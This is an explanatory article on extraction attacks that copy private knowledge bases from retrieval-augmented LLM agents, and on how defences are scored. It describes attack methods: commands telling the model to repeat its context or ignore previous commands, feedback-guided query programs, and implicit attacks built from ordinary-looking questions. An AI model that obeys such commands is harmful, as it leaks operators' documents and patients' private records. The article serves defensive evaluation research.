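# Measuring what defences against knowledge-base extraction cost: chunk recovery and answer similarity in retrieval-based LLM agents

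## How an agent answers from private documents, and how they can be copied

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages relevant to a query and gives them to a large language model (LLM) to answer from. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). A model on its own can draw only on its training data, but RAG lets it also answer from newer, more specialised or private documents without retraining. Companies use RAG for customer support, internal work and medical chatbots.

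The private collection behind such a system is its knowledge base. Anyone who can query the system can also try to copy the knowledge base through its answers, and a series of queries sent for that purpose is an extraction attack. Jiang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback-Guided Extraction of Knowledge Base from Retrieval-Augmented LLM Applications*, give the example of a medical assistant built on cases from many doctors. Someone who copies the cases can launch a rival assistant without collecting them from doctors. If the cases describe real patients, copying them also violates the patients' privacy. Some defences that make copying harder also make the answers worse, so a fair test of a defence needs to measure both how much an attacker still recovers and how good the answers to ordinary users remain.

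### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a clinic runs an assistant for its patients, with a knowledge base of 3,000 past exchanges between patients and doctors. A patient asks, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?"

When the clinic set up the system, software first cut the documents into chunks, the stored passages that the system retrieves. Here each exchange is one chunk. *Pirates of the RAG* (Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues, 2024) divided the records of a medical test system in the same way. Longer documents are split by a rule, such as the default in OpenAI's *vector stores*, which makes chunks of up to 800 tokens (words or pieces of words) with an overlap of 400 tokens between neighbours.

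An embedding model then turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings* explains that the distance between two embeddings measures how related their texts are. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and the individual numbers have no plain meaning, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, an exchange about painkillers for a patient on lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, has the embedding (2, 2, 0), one about eating less salt has (0, 3, 1), and one about a child's ear infection has (0, 1, 3). The same model now turns the new question into (2, 1, 0).

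To compare the question with a chunk, the system commonly uses cosine similarity: the cosine of the angle between the two lists, taken as arrows from a common starting point. For a question $q$ and a chunk $c$,

$$\cos(q,c)=\frac{q\cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the arrows. For the painkiller exchange this gives 6 / (√5 × √8), or about 0.95. The salt exchange scores 0.42 and the ear infection 0.14. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles.

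The retriever, the part of the system that selects chunks, ranks all 3,000 by this score and keeps the *k* highest, which is called top-*k* retrieval. With *k* = 2 and no closer match elsewhere in the collection, the painkiller and salt exchanges go into the prompt, next to the patient's question and the clinic's standing instructions. The generator, the language model that writes the answer, might then reply that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken the tablets, and that the patient should check with the doctor first. The patient sees only this reply, not the two exchanges. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write this process as $a = M(R(q,D)\,\Vert\,q)$, where the retriever $R$ picks passages from the data $D$, the system joins them to the query $q$, and the model $M$ produces the answer $a$.

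The value of *k* varies widely. Zeng and colleagues used 2, and Di Maio and colleagues used 3 or 5. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, a commercial service with a shutdown date in August 2026, put up to 20 chunks in the prompt. A deployed product can also be more complicated than the clinic's agent. File Search rewrote the user's query, ran a keyword search alongside the embedding search, and re-ranked the results.

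### What the attacker can see and do

Suppose another user of the clinic's assistant is an attacker. Security researchers first define a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Most tests of extraction assume a black box, meaning the attacker can only send queries and read answers. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker has no direct access to the knowledge base, the retriever or the system's standing instructions. The attacker can hold long conversations and use each answer to plan the next query. Nobody blocks the account while the attacker stays within a maximum number of queries, called the query budget.

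The attacker aims to copy the whole collection as faithfully as possible. Each query can expose at most *k* chunks, so the number of queries limits how much the attacker can copy. Copying 1,000 chunks with *k* = 5 takes at least 200 queries, and more in practice because the retriever often returns the same chunks again. When Di Maio and colleagues attacked a medical system of exactly this size, they recovered 56% of the chunks after 300 attack rounds and 96% after 4,305.

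The chunk recovery rate is the share of a collection's chunks that an attack extracts. Only the researcher who built the test can calculate it, because they hold the original collection. An attacker who does not know the collection's size cannot tell what share they have already extracted, as Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) point out in *SNAPRAG*.

A defence against extraction may do nothing against several similar attacks. A language model can reproduce passages of its *training* data, which it holds in its parameters rather than in a searchable store. Zeng and colleagues tested the two leaks separately and found that adding retrieved text made the model less likely to reveal training data, although the retrieved text itself leaked. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular record is present, such as whether someone was ever a patient of the clinic.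 An attacker who has the database password can copy the documents without querying the agent. Xie and colleagues exclude membership inference, break-ins and side channels (leaks through such things as timing) from their threat model. They say they aim to stop large-scale reconstruction, not to guarantee the privacy of any single fact. The clinic could therefore have a very low recovery rate and still leak an exchange that matters a great deal to one person.

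### Why the problem is hard

Keeping the private text from the model would protect it but would also prevent the assistant from answering from it. The painkiller exchange has to be in the prompt for the reply about ibuprofen to be useful, and a useful reply has to pass on part of the exchange. Xie and colleagues write that some disclosure is inevitable in any knowledge base put to use, and that the thing to prevent is systematic reconstruction. In their view, material too secret for even that much disclosure, such as a proprietary chemical process, should stay out of RAG systems altogether.

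Necessary disclosure covers the part of a document that a user's question calls for, while reconstruction is the recovery of the collection as a reusable whole. A patient who learns about ibuprofen is easy to tell apart from an attacker who leaves with 3,000 exchanges, but single answers are harder to classify because the same sentence can serve either purpose. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares two users. An ordinary user describes a cough, asks whether it could be a cold, and then asks how to treat a cold. The extractor asks for the main symptoms of the common cold with as much "source-level evidence" as possible, and then asks the same about heart disease. Neither of the extractor's questions is outrageous, but the requests for source text and the jump from one subject to another are suspicious, and an operator needs several queries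 to notice the jump.

Comparing each answer with the retrieved chunks does not reliably detect extraction either. A check for shared wording catches plain copying, but an attacker can evade it by asking for the text in another language or in code. A check for shared meaning would also flag answers to legitimate questions, since they rest on the same chunks. Xie and colleagues conclude that extraction differs from legitimate use in the user's intent, which the text of an answer does not reveal, and that operators often discover a leak only after much of the collection has been copied.

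The training that makes a generator a better assistant also makes it better at copying out its prompt on request. The generator receives the clinic's instructions, the retrieved chunks and the user's query as one stretch of text, and it has been trained to follow instructions. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, asked ten open models to copy out whatever text came before the query. They scored the output with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The best score at each model size rose with the size, and Qwen1.5-Chat with 72 billion parameters reached 99 out of 100. Four models that had gone through instruction tuning (training to do as the user asks) scored on average 66 points higher than the same models without it. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction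 Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, also found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reproduced more retrieved text on command than two smaller open models did. These scores concern only the chunks that a query happened to retrieve, so even a model that copies its prompt perfectly reveals only *k* chunks at a time.

### From repeated passages to whole collections

Serious research on this attack began in February 2024, when the Zeng and Qi–Zhang papers appeared. Zeng and colleagues saw that an attacker's query must make the retriever fetch private text and make the generator repeat it. They therefore built each query from some content to steer the search and a command such as "Please repeat all the context".

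The command to repeat documents also affects which documents the system retrieves, because the system embeds the whole query. A long command therefore gives all the attacker's queries similar embeddings. When Zeng and colleagues used a longer command to ignore previous commands and repeat all the inputs, the system retrieved fewer different documents. With no command, it retrieved a wide variety of documents but repeated little of their text.

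Their main test used a collection of 200,000 medical dialogues and 250 queries with random web text as the content. With GPT-3.5-turbo as the generator, 115 of the 250 queries produced at least 20 tokens copied directly from the data. That is a high rate per query, but the attack yielded only 112 distinct outputs that closely resembled stored dialogues, less than 0.1% of the collection. The experiment showed that retrieved text leaks, but did not establish whether an attacker could copy a whole collection this way.

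Qi, Zhang and colleagues attacked 25 custom GPTs, chatbots that people had built on OpenAI's platform with their own files, and reported that every one leaked stored text within two queries. (In the conference version, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the success rate "near-perfect".) With 100 queries, they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book and 3% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection. That 3% is some 50,000 words, more than the roughly 32,000 recovered from the book, so the percentages differ mainly because the collections differ in size. The book was also the first *Harry Potter* novel, which may well have been in the model's training data, and the questions covered it chapter by chapter. The Wikipedia articles were all newer than November 2023, and the attack assumed no knowledge of their subjects.

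These attacks had no way to learn from their own results. Later in 2024 Jiang and colleagues automated the process with a program that uses stolen chunks to write the next queries and adds fresh topics to avoid staying on one subject. It recovered over 70% of the chunks from applications that the researchers had built from public data on OpenAI's and ByteDance's platforms. In December Di Maio and colleagues introduced a program that drops topics once they return only familiar text. It extracted between 79% and 96% of three test collections when it ran until it found nothing new, and the attacker needed only open-source tools that fit on a home computer. By November 2026 Coşğun and colleagues had developed an attack that doesn't require the attacker to run a language model. Their program alters words in stolen chunks to make new queries, and it recovered up to 96.9% of a collection within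 a fixed budget.

### What "agent" means in the main experiments

Di Maio and colleagues use "agent" to mean a chatbot-like system that answers questions by RAG. This is looser than the meaning in much writing about AI, where an agent is a model that plans and acts with tools. They built three agents, each with its own generator, embedding model and knowledge base. Xie and colleagues, whose experiments give the fullest comparison of defences under the same conditions, rebuilt all three with 500 chunks each and gave one a newer generator.

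| Retrieval agent | Generator | Embedding model | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | BGE-large v1.5 | ChatDoctor: conversations between patients and doctors |
| B | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, in its reasoning mode | E5-large-v2 | Mini-Wikipedia: encyclopaedia text |
| C | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | GTE-large v1.5 | Mini-BioASQ: biomedical text |

The model, the embeddings and the documents all change from one agent to the next, so if agent B leaks less than agent A, the comparison cannot show which differences caused it. The generators are also small, and Qi, Zhang and colleagues found that larger ones copy more faithfully.

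In all three, the user's query goes straight to the retriever, with no choice among tools. In the systems that Zang and colleagues studied, a language model first decides which tool to call and writes the search terms. It may reduce a detailed description of symptoms to the single word "headache" and so fetch the same records as the previous query. This hinders an attacker only slightly. An attack designed for such systems recovered 74% of the records on average when the attacker had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66% without them.

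## Chunk recovery rate: counting copied passages

The usual way to compare how well two defences prevent copying is by the chunk recovery rate (CRR). After the attack, the researcher checks which of the original chunks at least one of the attacker's outputs reproduces closely enough, and calculates:

$$\mathrm{CRR}=\frac{\text{number of chunks recovered at least once}}{\text{number of chunks in the knowledge base}}$$

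"Closely enough" needs a rule. Xie and colleagues count a chunk $c$ as recovered only if some output $o$ meets two conditions:

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(o,c)>0.5\quad\text{and}\quad\cos(o,c)>0.85$$

ROUGE-L compares the wording of the two texts, and the cosine similarity of their embeddings compares the meaning. Xie and colleagues apply the rule to everything the attacker collected over the whole attack, which can last 1,500 attempts. A chunk counts only once, however often the attacker copied it. Each knowledge base has 500 chunks, so each recovered chunk adds 0.2 percentage points to the rate. The attack program of Di Maio and colleagues recovered 97.4% of the chunks, or about 487, from agent A with no defence.

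### How ROUGE-L scores shared wording

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Suppose one of the clinic's chunks reads "Do not take ibuprofen with lisinopril without asking your doctor", and the attacker obtains "You should not take ibuprofen with lisinopril before asking a doctor". The longest common subsequence is "not take ibuprofen with lisinopril asking doctor", which has seven words.

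If the output has $m$ words, the chunk has $n$ words and the common subsequence has $L$, there are three possible scores:

$$P=\frac{L}{m}\qquad R=\frac{L}{n}\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the output that matches the chunk. Recall, $R$, is the share of the chunk that appears in the output. F1 combines them and is low if either is low. In the ibuprofen example, the output has 11 words and the chunk has 10, so precision is 0.64, recall is 0.70 and F1 is 0.67. The output passes the word test.

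When the two texts are equally long, F1 is the share of words that appear in both in the same order. A 20-word output that shares 12 words in order with a 20-word chunk scores 12/20, or 0.6, and also passes. A chunk can therefore count as recovered when eight of the 20 words are wrong.

A threshold of 0.5 seems reasonable for the medical and encyclopaedia text in the main experiments, but on a collection of code it would classify many ordinary answers as theft. The threshold has to be well above zero because any two English texts share some words in order, such as "the", "of" and "you". *RAGLeak* (2026), a study of backdoors that leak private data from RAG systems, includes scores for ordinary use with no attack. With a small Qwen model as the generator, ordinary answers scored 0.18 on average against medical text and 0.07 against emails, and none exceeded 0.5. On a collection of computer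 code, the average was 0.46, and 44% of ordinary answers exceeded 0.5. A useful answer about code probably has to quote some of it.

### What the meaning test adds

A word test alone can wrongly match records that share stock phrases. Replies in the medical data contain sentences such as "Thank you for using Chat Doctor". Two short replies made up largely of such sentences could pass the word test even if they are about different illnesses. The embedding test should reject most of these pairs.

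An embedding test alone would be too lenient in another way, because a summary of the painkiller exchange, or a different exchange about the same drugs, can have an embedding close to the original without copying it. Xie and colleagues exclude summaries because they define the attacker's goal as faithful reconstruction. They argue that a summary loses detail, order and technical content that no later processing can restore, and that an attacker who holds only a summary can't tell which parts the model made up. Because of this choice, the recovery rate leaves out an answer that gives every fact in other words, even though that answer still leaks those facts.

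Neither test checks whether the copy is correct. If the generator reproduces a 20-word chunk but changes the dose of a drug, F1 is 0.95 and the embedding will probably barely change. The chunk counts as recovered, although a rival assistant built on it would give dangerous advice.

### Why a perfect copy can score zero

The F1 score falls as an output gets longer, even if the extra words are unrelated to the chunk. If a 60-word answer contains a 20-word chunk word for word, recall is 1, precision is 20/60, and F1 is 40/80, or 0.5. The answer fails because the score must exceed 0.5. In general, an answer that contains a whole chunk passes only if it is less than three times as long as the chunk.

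This becomes a serious problem when an answer contains several chunks, which is what an attacker wants. Suppose the retriever selects five chunks of $n$ words each and the generator copies them all perfectly. The answer has $5n$ words, so each chunk scores $2n/(5n+n)$, or 0.33, and all five fail. An attack that copied five chunks perfectly per query could therefore have a recovery rate of zero. With two chunks in the answer, each would score 0.67 and count. With three, each would score exactly 0.5.

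Scoring by recall would solve this problem, since each of the five chunks has a recall of 1. But it would create another, because a very long answer shares many common words with almost any chunk. It is better to split the answer into its separate passages before scoring. Each passage is then the same length as its original, and all five score 1. The recovery rate therefore depends heavily on this split.

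Attackers also split answers, because they need clean chunks to write further queries. Jiang and colleagues collect the prompt templates of popular RAG frameworks and write search patterns to find the retrieved text when a model repeats such a template. Di Maio and colleagues ask the agent for a structured list, inspect the first answer and write simple rules to split later answers. Coşğun and colleagues have the model put a tag before and after each chunk.

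Xie and colleagues write only that they compare "the generated output" with the original chunk. They give no rule for splitting the output and don't say whether their ROUGE-L score is precision, recall or F1. They probably scored the separate passages that the attack programs had already cut out. Di Maio and colleagues set agent A to retrieve five chunks per query. If Xie and colleagues kept that setting and scored whole answers by F1, faithful copying could not have produced their rate of 97.4%.

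The splitting step can also affect the comparison of defences. If a defence makes the agent write one continuous paragraph, the attacker's software may no longer find where one chunk ends and the next begins. The measured rate would then fall even if the paragraph copied sentences exactly.

### Five papers, five rules

Zeng and colleagues were already using the 0.5 threshold in February 2024, when they counted the outputs with a ROUGE-L score above it. They reported numbers of prompts and outputs, not a share of the collection. Later that year, Jiang and colleagues reported a chunk recovery rate, which they describe as the attack's ability to retrieve complete chunks. Their definition has no similarity threshold.

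Jiang and colleagues measured the quality of the recovered chunks separately. The semantic similarity between copies and originals was 1 after rounding. They also measured edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the copy into the original, divided by the length of the longer text. In their local tests it ranged from 0.013 to 0.049, or 13 to 49 changes per 1,000 characters, and most of the differences were in punctuation. Under the 0.5 rule, a much rougher copy counts the same as these nearly exact ones.

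*RAGFort* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites Jiang and colleagues for the measure but uses the two thresholds, 0.5 for wording and 0.85 for meaning. Xie and colleagues use the same thresholds and credit the double test to Di Maio and colleagues, whose published rule sets no minimum for embedding similarity. That rule uses embeddings to find the original chunk closest to each stolen passage, then requires a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.5 for the pair.

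| Paper | Word test | Meaning test | Splitting of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | No threshold in the definition | Separate score, no threshold | Search patterns based on prompt templates |
| Di Maio and colleagues | ROUGE-L of at least 0.5 | Embeddings choose the pair, no threshold | Rules fitted to the format of the first answer |
| Li and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | Above 0.85, by Sentence-BERT or BERTScore | No rule given |
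| Xie and colleagues | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | Above 0.85, by the agent's own embedding model | No rule given |
| Coşğun and colleagues | ROUGE-L F1 above 0.5 | None | Tags around each chunk |

Some of these differences are probably harmless. "At least 0.5" and "above 0.5" give different results only for scores of exactly 0.5, such as that of the 60-word answer. Others could matter more. Di Maio and colleagues match each stolen passage to one original, so a passage can recover only one chunk. Coşğun and colleagues, who call their measure the extraction rate, accept any stolen passage that scores high enough, so one passage could recover two nearly identical chunks. They also have no meaning test, so their rule can only be less strict than that of Xie and colleagues when both are applied to the same passages.

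A similarity of 0.85 also means different things under different models, because two embedding models can give the same pair of texts different cosine similarities. Li and colleagues name Sentence-BERT, which makes one embedding for a whole text, or BERTScore, which matches texts token by token, and the two may disagree on which pairs score above 0.85. Xie and colleagues use each agent's own retrieval embedding model. Their three agents have different models, so the meaning test may be stricter for one agent than for another. This doesn't affect comparisons between defences on the same agent, because the test stays the same.

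### Collection size and query budget

Even if every paper used the same counting rule, a recovery rate would mean little without the size of the collection and the number of queries. Four of the papers tested Jiang and colleagues' attack program, known as RAG-Thief or CopyBreakRAG, on undefended collections of conversations between patients and doctors. The results below are for one generator in each paper.

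| Test | Chunks in the collection | Budget | Recovery rate | Chunks recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4 | 100 | 200 queries | 61.0% | 61 |
| Di Maio and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,000 | 300 attacks | 42.1% | 421 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen-14B | 2,500 | 300 starting prompts, then 10 queries per round | 57.2% | 1,429 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 500 | 1,500 attempts | 73.4% | 367 |

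The rates run from 42% to 73% and have little relation to the amount of text the attacker obtained. Jiang and colleagues report a higher rate than Li and colleagues, but the attacker recovered 61 chunks in one test and more than 1,400 in the other. The tests also differ in their generators, scoring rules and the attacker's starting knowledge. Xie and colleagues, for example, start the attack with ten prompts on the agent's subject. Readers can't tell from the table how much each difference affects the rates.

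Collection size and query budget matter so much partly because they determine how many chances the attacker has to extract each chunk. Jiang and colleagues retrieved three chunks for each of 200 queries, which makes 600 retrievals from a collection of 100 chunks, or an average of six per chunk. Di Maio and colleagues retrieved five chunks in each of 300 attacks, which makes 1,500 retrievals from 1,000 chunks, or an average of 1.5 per chunk. The attacker therefore had about four times as many chances per chunk in the test with the smaller collection.

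Di Maio and colleagues also ran RAG-Thief on the same agent for longer, which shows the effect of the budget alone. Its recovery rate rose from 42.1% after 300 attacks to 68.6% after 1,465. The gains usually shrink as the attack goes on and repeats become more common. In one test by Coşğun and colleagues, their program needed 997 queries to recover half of a 1,000-chunk collection, and about as many again to reach 69.7%.

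The budgets are in different units. An "attack" in the paper by Di Maio and colleagues may take several queries, because most of the programs they tested try up to four copying commands until one works. A program may also stop before using up its budget. On one of the agents in the paper by Coşğun and colleagues, RAG-Thief stopped after 350 of 2,000 permitted queries, having recovered 16.5% of the collection.

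The choice of query budget can make a defence look strong or weak. A defence might only slow the attacker down, for example by halving the number of new chunks each query yields. It would show a large benefit in a test with 200 queries, but almost none in a test long enough for the attacker to copy nearly everything anyway. A fair comparison needs the same attack, collection, scoring rule and query budget for every defence.

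### Measuring retrieval and copying separately

A recovery rate can be low either because the attacker's queries keep retrieving the same few chunks or because the generator fails to copy what the retriever selects. The benchmark that Qi and colleagues presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2026 measures each cause separately.

Let $D^*$ be the set of chunks the attacker wants, which is the whole collection $D$ if the attacker wants everything. Query number $t$ retrieves the chunks $R^t$ and produces the answer $A^t$. After $T$ queries the system has retrieved $N=\sum_{t=1}^{T}|R^t|$ items, counting repeats. Retrieval effectiveness is the number of different wanted chunks among them, divided by $N$:

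$$\mathrm{EE^R}=\frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}R^t\right)\cap D^*\right|}{N}$$

Generation effectiveness measures how closely the answers match what the system retrieved:

$$\mathrm{EE^G}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\psi(A^t,R^t)$$

Here $\psi$ is a similarity score. Qi and colleagues calculate it once with ROUGE-L and once with the cosine similarity of embeddings, and report the two results separately. The combined measure keeps only those retrieved chunks whose similarity to the matching part of the answer exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If $R^{t*}$ is the set of such chunks for query $t$, then

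$$\mathrm{EE}=\frac{\left|\left(\bigcup_{t=1}^{T}R^{t*}\right)\cap D^*\right|}{N}$$

Two attacks on an undefended collection of Vietnamese medical questions show why it is useful to measure retrieval and generation separately. The first attack built its queries from random tokens and added a command to repeat the retrieved text. Its generation effectiveness, measured by ROUGE-L, was 100%, but its retrieval effectiveness was only 7.5%. The generator copied everything it was given, but the attacker kept receiving the same chunks. The second, IKEA, is an implicit attack that asks ordinary-looking questions and collects the answers. It retrieved a greater variety of chunks, with a retrieval effectiveness of 24.17%, but its generation effectiveness was 1.98%.

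Part of that second gap comes from the scoring. When an attacker demands verbatim text, Qi and colleagues match each part of the answer to one retrieved chunk and add up the scores. Because an answer to an ordinary question blends its sources, the researchers instead compare it with all the retrieved chunks joined into one text. This gives a single score of at most 1, which the formula as written still divides by the number of chunks retrieved. With five chunks per query, IKEA could not score above 20% even if the answer copied all five.

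All three measures divide by the number of items retrieved, whereas the chunk recovery rate divides by the size of the collection, so it can move in the opposite direction from them. For example, a retriever might select two chunks at a time from a collection of ten. The first query retrieves chunks 1 and 2, the second 2 and 3, and the third 3 and 4. The generator copies the chunks perfectly for the first two queries and refuses the third. The attacker continues and has copied all ten chunks after 20 queries.

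| | After 3 queries | After 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Items retrieved, counting repeats | 6 | 40 |
| Different chunks retrieved | 4 | 10 |
| Different chunks copied | 3 | 10 |
| Retrieval effectiveness | 4/6 = 67% | 10/40 = 25% |
| Combined effectiveness | 3/6 = 50% | 10/40 = 25% |
| Chunk recovery rate | 3/10 = 30% | 10/10 = 100% |

The attacker now has the entire collection, and the combined effectiveness has halved. It measures how efficiently the attacker uses each retrieved item, so it falls as repeats pile up. If both measures use the same test for a copied chunk and the attacker wants the whole collection, then

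$$\mathrm{CRR}=\mathrm{EE}\times\frac{N}{|D|}$$

The two measures rank attacks in the same order as long as every attack retrieves the same number of items from the same collection. A defence that removes weakly related chunks before they reach the generator breaks this condition by making $N$ smaller. When Qi and colleagues added such a filter, IKEA's average retrieval effectiveness rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. A filter can't make a given query retrieve more chunks, so the rise most likely comes from the smaller denominator, and the attacker may well have obtained less text than before.

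Qi and colleagues changed the fraction again to compare storing the same documents as whole records, fixed-length chunks or short statements that link two things. One stored item holds a very different amount of text in each case, so they divided the number of pieces of key private information retrieved by the number of tokens retrieved. The chunk recovery rate does not correct for the amount of text. If an operator cuts the same documents into longer chunks, each recovered chunk gives the attacker more text, and the same percentage can represent a different set of stolen facts.

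## Leakage that chunk recovery does not count

An answer can reveal a chunk's important content without meeting the tests for recovery. Suppose the clinic's chunk reads "Do not take ibuprofen with lisinopril without asking your doctor", and the assistant tells an attacker, "People on lisinopril should check with a physician before using ibuprofen". The advice is the same, but the sentences share only three words, in the opposite order, so the longest common subsequence is one word and the ROUGE-L score is 2/21, or about 0.10. This paraphrase doesn't count as recovery. It harms no patient, because the advice contains nothing personal, but a rival assistant could use it as well as the original.

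A French translation of the chunk would also fail the word test, though it may pass once the attacker translates it back into English. Xie and colleagues intend their thresholds to apply after the attacker has decoded a disguised output, so a translation counts only if the researcher translates it back before scoring. A French copy harms the clinic, or a patient named in the text, about as much as an English one.

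Suppose the attacker gets the assistant to copy, word for word, a 12-word sentence containing a diagnosis from a 200-word patient record. The score is 24/212, or 0.11, so the leak doesn't count, although that sentence may be the one the patient most wanted to keep private. In general, an exact excerpt of $m$ words from a chunk of $n$ words scores $2m/(m+n)$, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5 only if the excerpt is longer than a third of the chunk.

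An attacker can also work out a fact that no single answer contains. Suppose the assistant mentions in one answer that the only vet in a village takes lithium, and explains in another that the clinic prescribes lithium only for bipolar disorder. The attacker now knows the vet's diagnosis. The recovery rule cannot detect this leak because it compares each output with each chunk separately.

### Collecting a knowledge base with ordinary questions

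An implicit attack produces these cases systematically, because most answers to ordinary questions are paraphrases.

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called IKEA. It starts from the system's general subject, such as healthcare, which is usually public. A language model lists concepts related to the subject and writes a natural question about each. The attack avoids concepts similar to those that led to refusals or irrelevant answers. After a useful answer, it moves to a neighbouring concept, and when the answers become repetitive, it starts again elsewhere.

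A check for copied text barely affects such an attack. Wang, Qu and colleagues blocked every answer that scored 0.5 or more on ROUGE-L against a retrieved document. On medical dialogues, the share of IKEA's queries that received a usable answer fell only from 92% to 91%. For *Pirates of the RAG*, an explicit attack, it fell from 99% to 26%. The filter blocks much of what the chunk recovery rate counts, so it could greatly lower that rate while doing almost nothing against IKEA.

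The paper's introduction reports that IKEA extracted over 91% of text chunks. This figure is the number of different documents retrieved divided by the maximum number that the queries could have retrieved. With four documents per query, 256 queries can retrieve at most 1,024 documents, so the attack reached less than 1% of the full medical dataset, which has 112,000 rows. The paper also uses "chunk recovery rate" to mean the average ROUGE-L score between an answer and the closest retrieved document, so IKEA's score of 0.28 on the medical data does not mean that it recovered 28% of the chunks.

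*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAGCrawler, which keeps better track of the information it has already obtained. It turns each answer into a knowledge graph, a network of things linked by the relations between them. In a collection of software support notes, for example, the graph might contain three known faults but repairs for only two. RAGCrawler would then ask about the missing repair. It prioritises things that have already produced new information and those with few links so far.

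RAGCrawler's design follows from a result about coverage problems. Each query retrieves a set of chunks, and the attacker wants to retrieve as many different chunks as possible with a fixed number of queries. A chunk adds nothing the second time, so returns diminish. Under these conditions, an attacker who always chooses the query with the largest expected gain achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the expected coverage of the best possible strategy. A real attacker can't calculate that gain, because the system doesn't reveal which chunks it retrieved. RAGCrawler estimates it from how much each answer adds to the graph, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to RAGCrawler itself.

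### Coverage, semantic fidelity and substitute systems

Since implicit attacks rarely copy, researchers need other ways to measure their success. The coverage rate is the share of all chunks that the system retrieved for the attacker's successful queries. If $R(q)$ is the set of chunks retrieved for query $q$, $Q_{\text{useful}}$ is the set of queries that received a useful answer, and $D$ is the collection, then

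$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{q\in Q_{\text{useful}}}R(q)\right|}{|D|}$$

The researcher calculates coverage from the system's retrieval logs, which the attacker never sees. Its numerator is similar to that of retrieval effectiveness, but its denominator is the size of the collection, so repeated retrievals do not lower it.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues tested RAGCrawler on four collections of 1,000 documents each, with four generators and 1,000 queries per attack. Its mean coverage was 66.8%, compared with 46.1% for IKEA and 9.6% for RAG-Thief, the explicit attack from Jiang and colleagues. When the generator was GPT-4o mini, RAG-Thief's coverage was 0%, while RAGCrawler's ranged from 46.5% to 79.9%. A language model assigned to detect malicious intent flagged only 1.07% of RAGCrawler's questions.

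The budget was large for the size of the collections. The system retrieved ten documents per query, for a total of 10,000 retrievals, an average of ten per document. Some collections also took many more queries to cover than others. RAGCrawler needed 568 to cover 70% of the medical dialogues, but 4,040 to cover the same share of TREC-COVID, a collection of Covid-19 research papers.

Semantic fidelity measures how close the stolen answers come to the meaning of the originals. For each document $d$, the researcher finds the answer $e$ in the stolen set $A$ with the most similar embedding, and then averages these best scores over the whole collection:

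$$\mathrm{SF}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}\max_{e\in A}\cos(d,e)$$

RAGCrawler averaged 0.605, IKEA 0.559 and RAG-Thief 0.417. These scores are hard to interpret because two texts on the same subject usually have fairly similar embeddings, even if neither is based on the other. In one test on NFCorpus, a collection about health and nutrition, RAGCrawler covered 79.7% of the documents and scored 0.698. RAG-Thief covered only 6.1% and still scored 0.451, nearly two-thirds of RAGCrawler's score.

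A more practical test is to build a substitute, a new retrieval agent that uses the stolen answers as its knowledge base. Yao, Zhang and colleagues asked each substitute about 2,000 questions and compared its answers with those of the original system. The substitutes built from answers stolen by RAGCrawler answered between 38.1% and 52.6% of the questions and refused the rest. The embedding similarity between their answers and the original's ranged from 0.590 to 0.699. The wording was much less similar, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.23 to 0.24.

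Answer similarity can also be fairly high for a poor substitute. On NFCorpus, the substitute built from RAG-Thief's output answered only 4.5% of the questions but still scored 0.516, compared with 0.699 for RAGCrawler's. The share of questions answered separates useful substitutes from useless ones more clearly.

### The same attacks scored both ways

Coşğun and colleagues give the best evidence of how much the choice of measure matters, because they scored the same attacks by both wording and coverage. They ran RAGCrawler and their own explicit attack, SNAPRAG, against five agents with 1,000 chunks each, using 1,000 queries per attack. The "copied" columns give the extraction rate, which requires a ROUGE-L score above 0.5.

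| Knowledge base | RAGCrawler: copied | RAGCrawler: covered | SNAPRAG: copied | SNAPRAG: covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-BioASQ | 0.1% | 49.0% | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| Mini-Wikipedia | 1.0% | 63.9% | 50.6% | 51.5% |
| Neural Bridge RAG | 0.4% | 38.4% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| TREC-COVID | 0.2% | 73.4% | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| SciDocs | 0.5% | 84.1% | 96.9% | 97.3% |

RAGCrawler copied at most ten chunks from any agent, yet its useful queries drew on 384 to 841 chunks. A researcher who looked only at the recovery rate would conclude that RAGCrawler failed completely on all five agents.

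For SNAPRAG, the two measures differ by at most slightly more than one percentage point. When an attack instructs the generator to repeat the retrieved text and the generator does so, nearly every retrieved chunk appears in the output. The recovery rate is therefore a good measure of explicit attacks.

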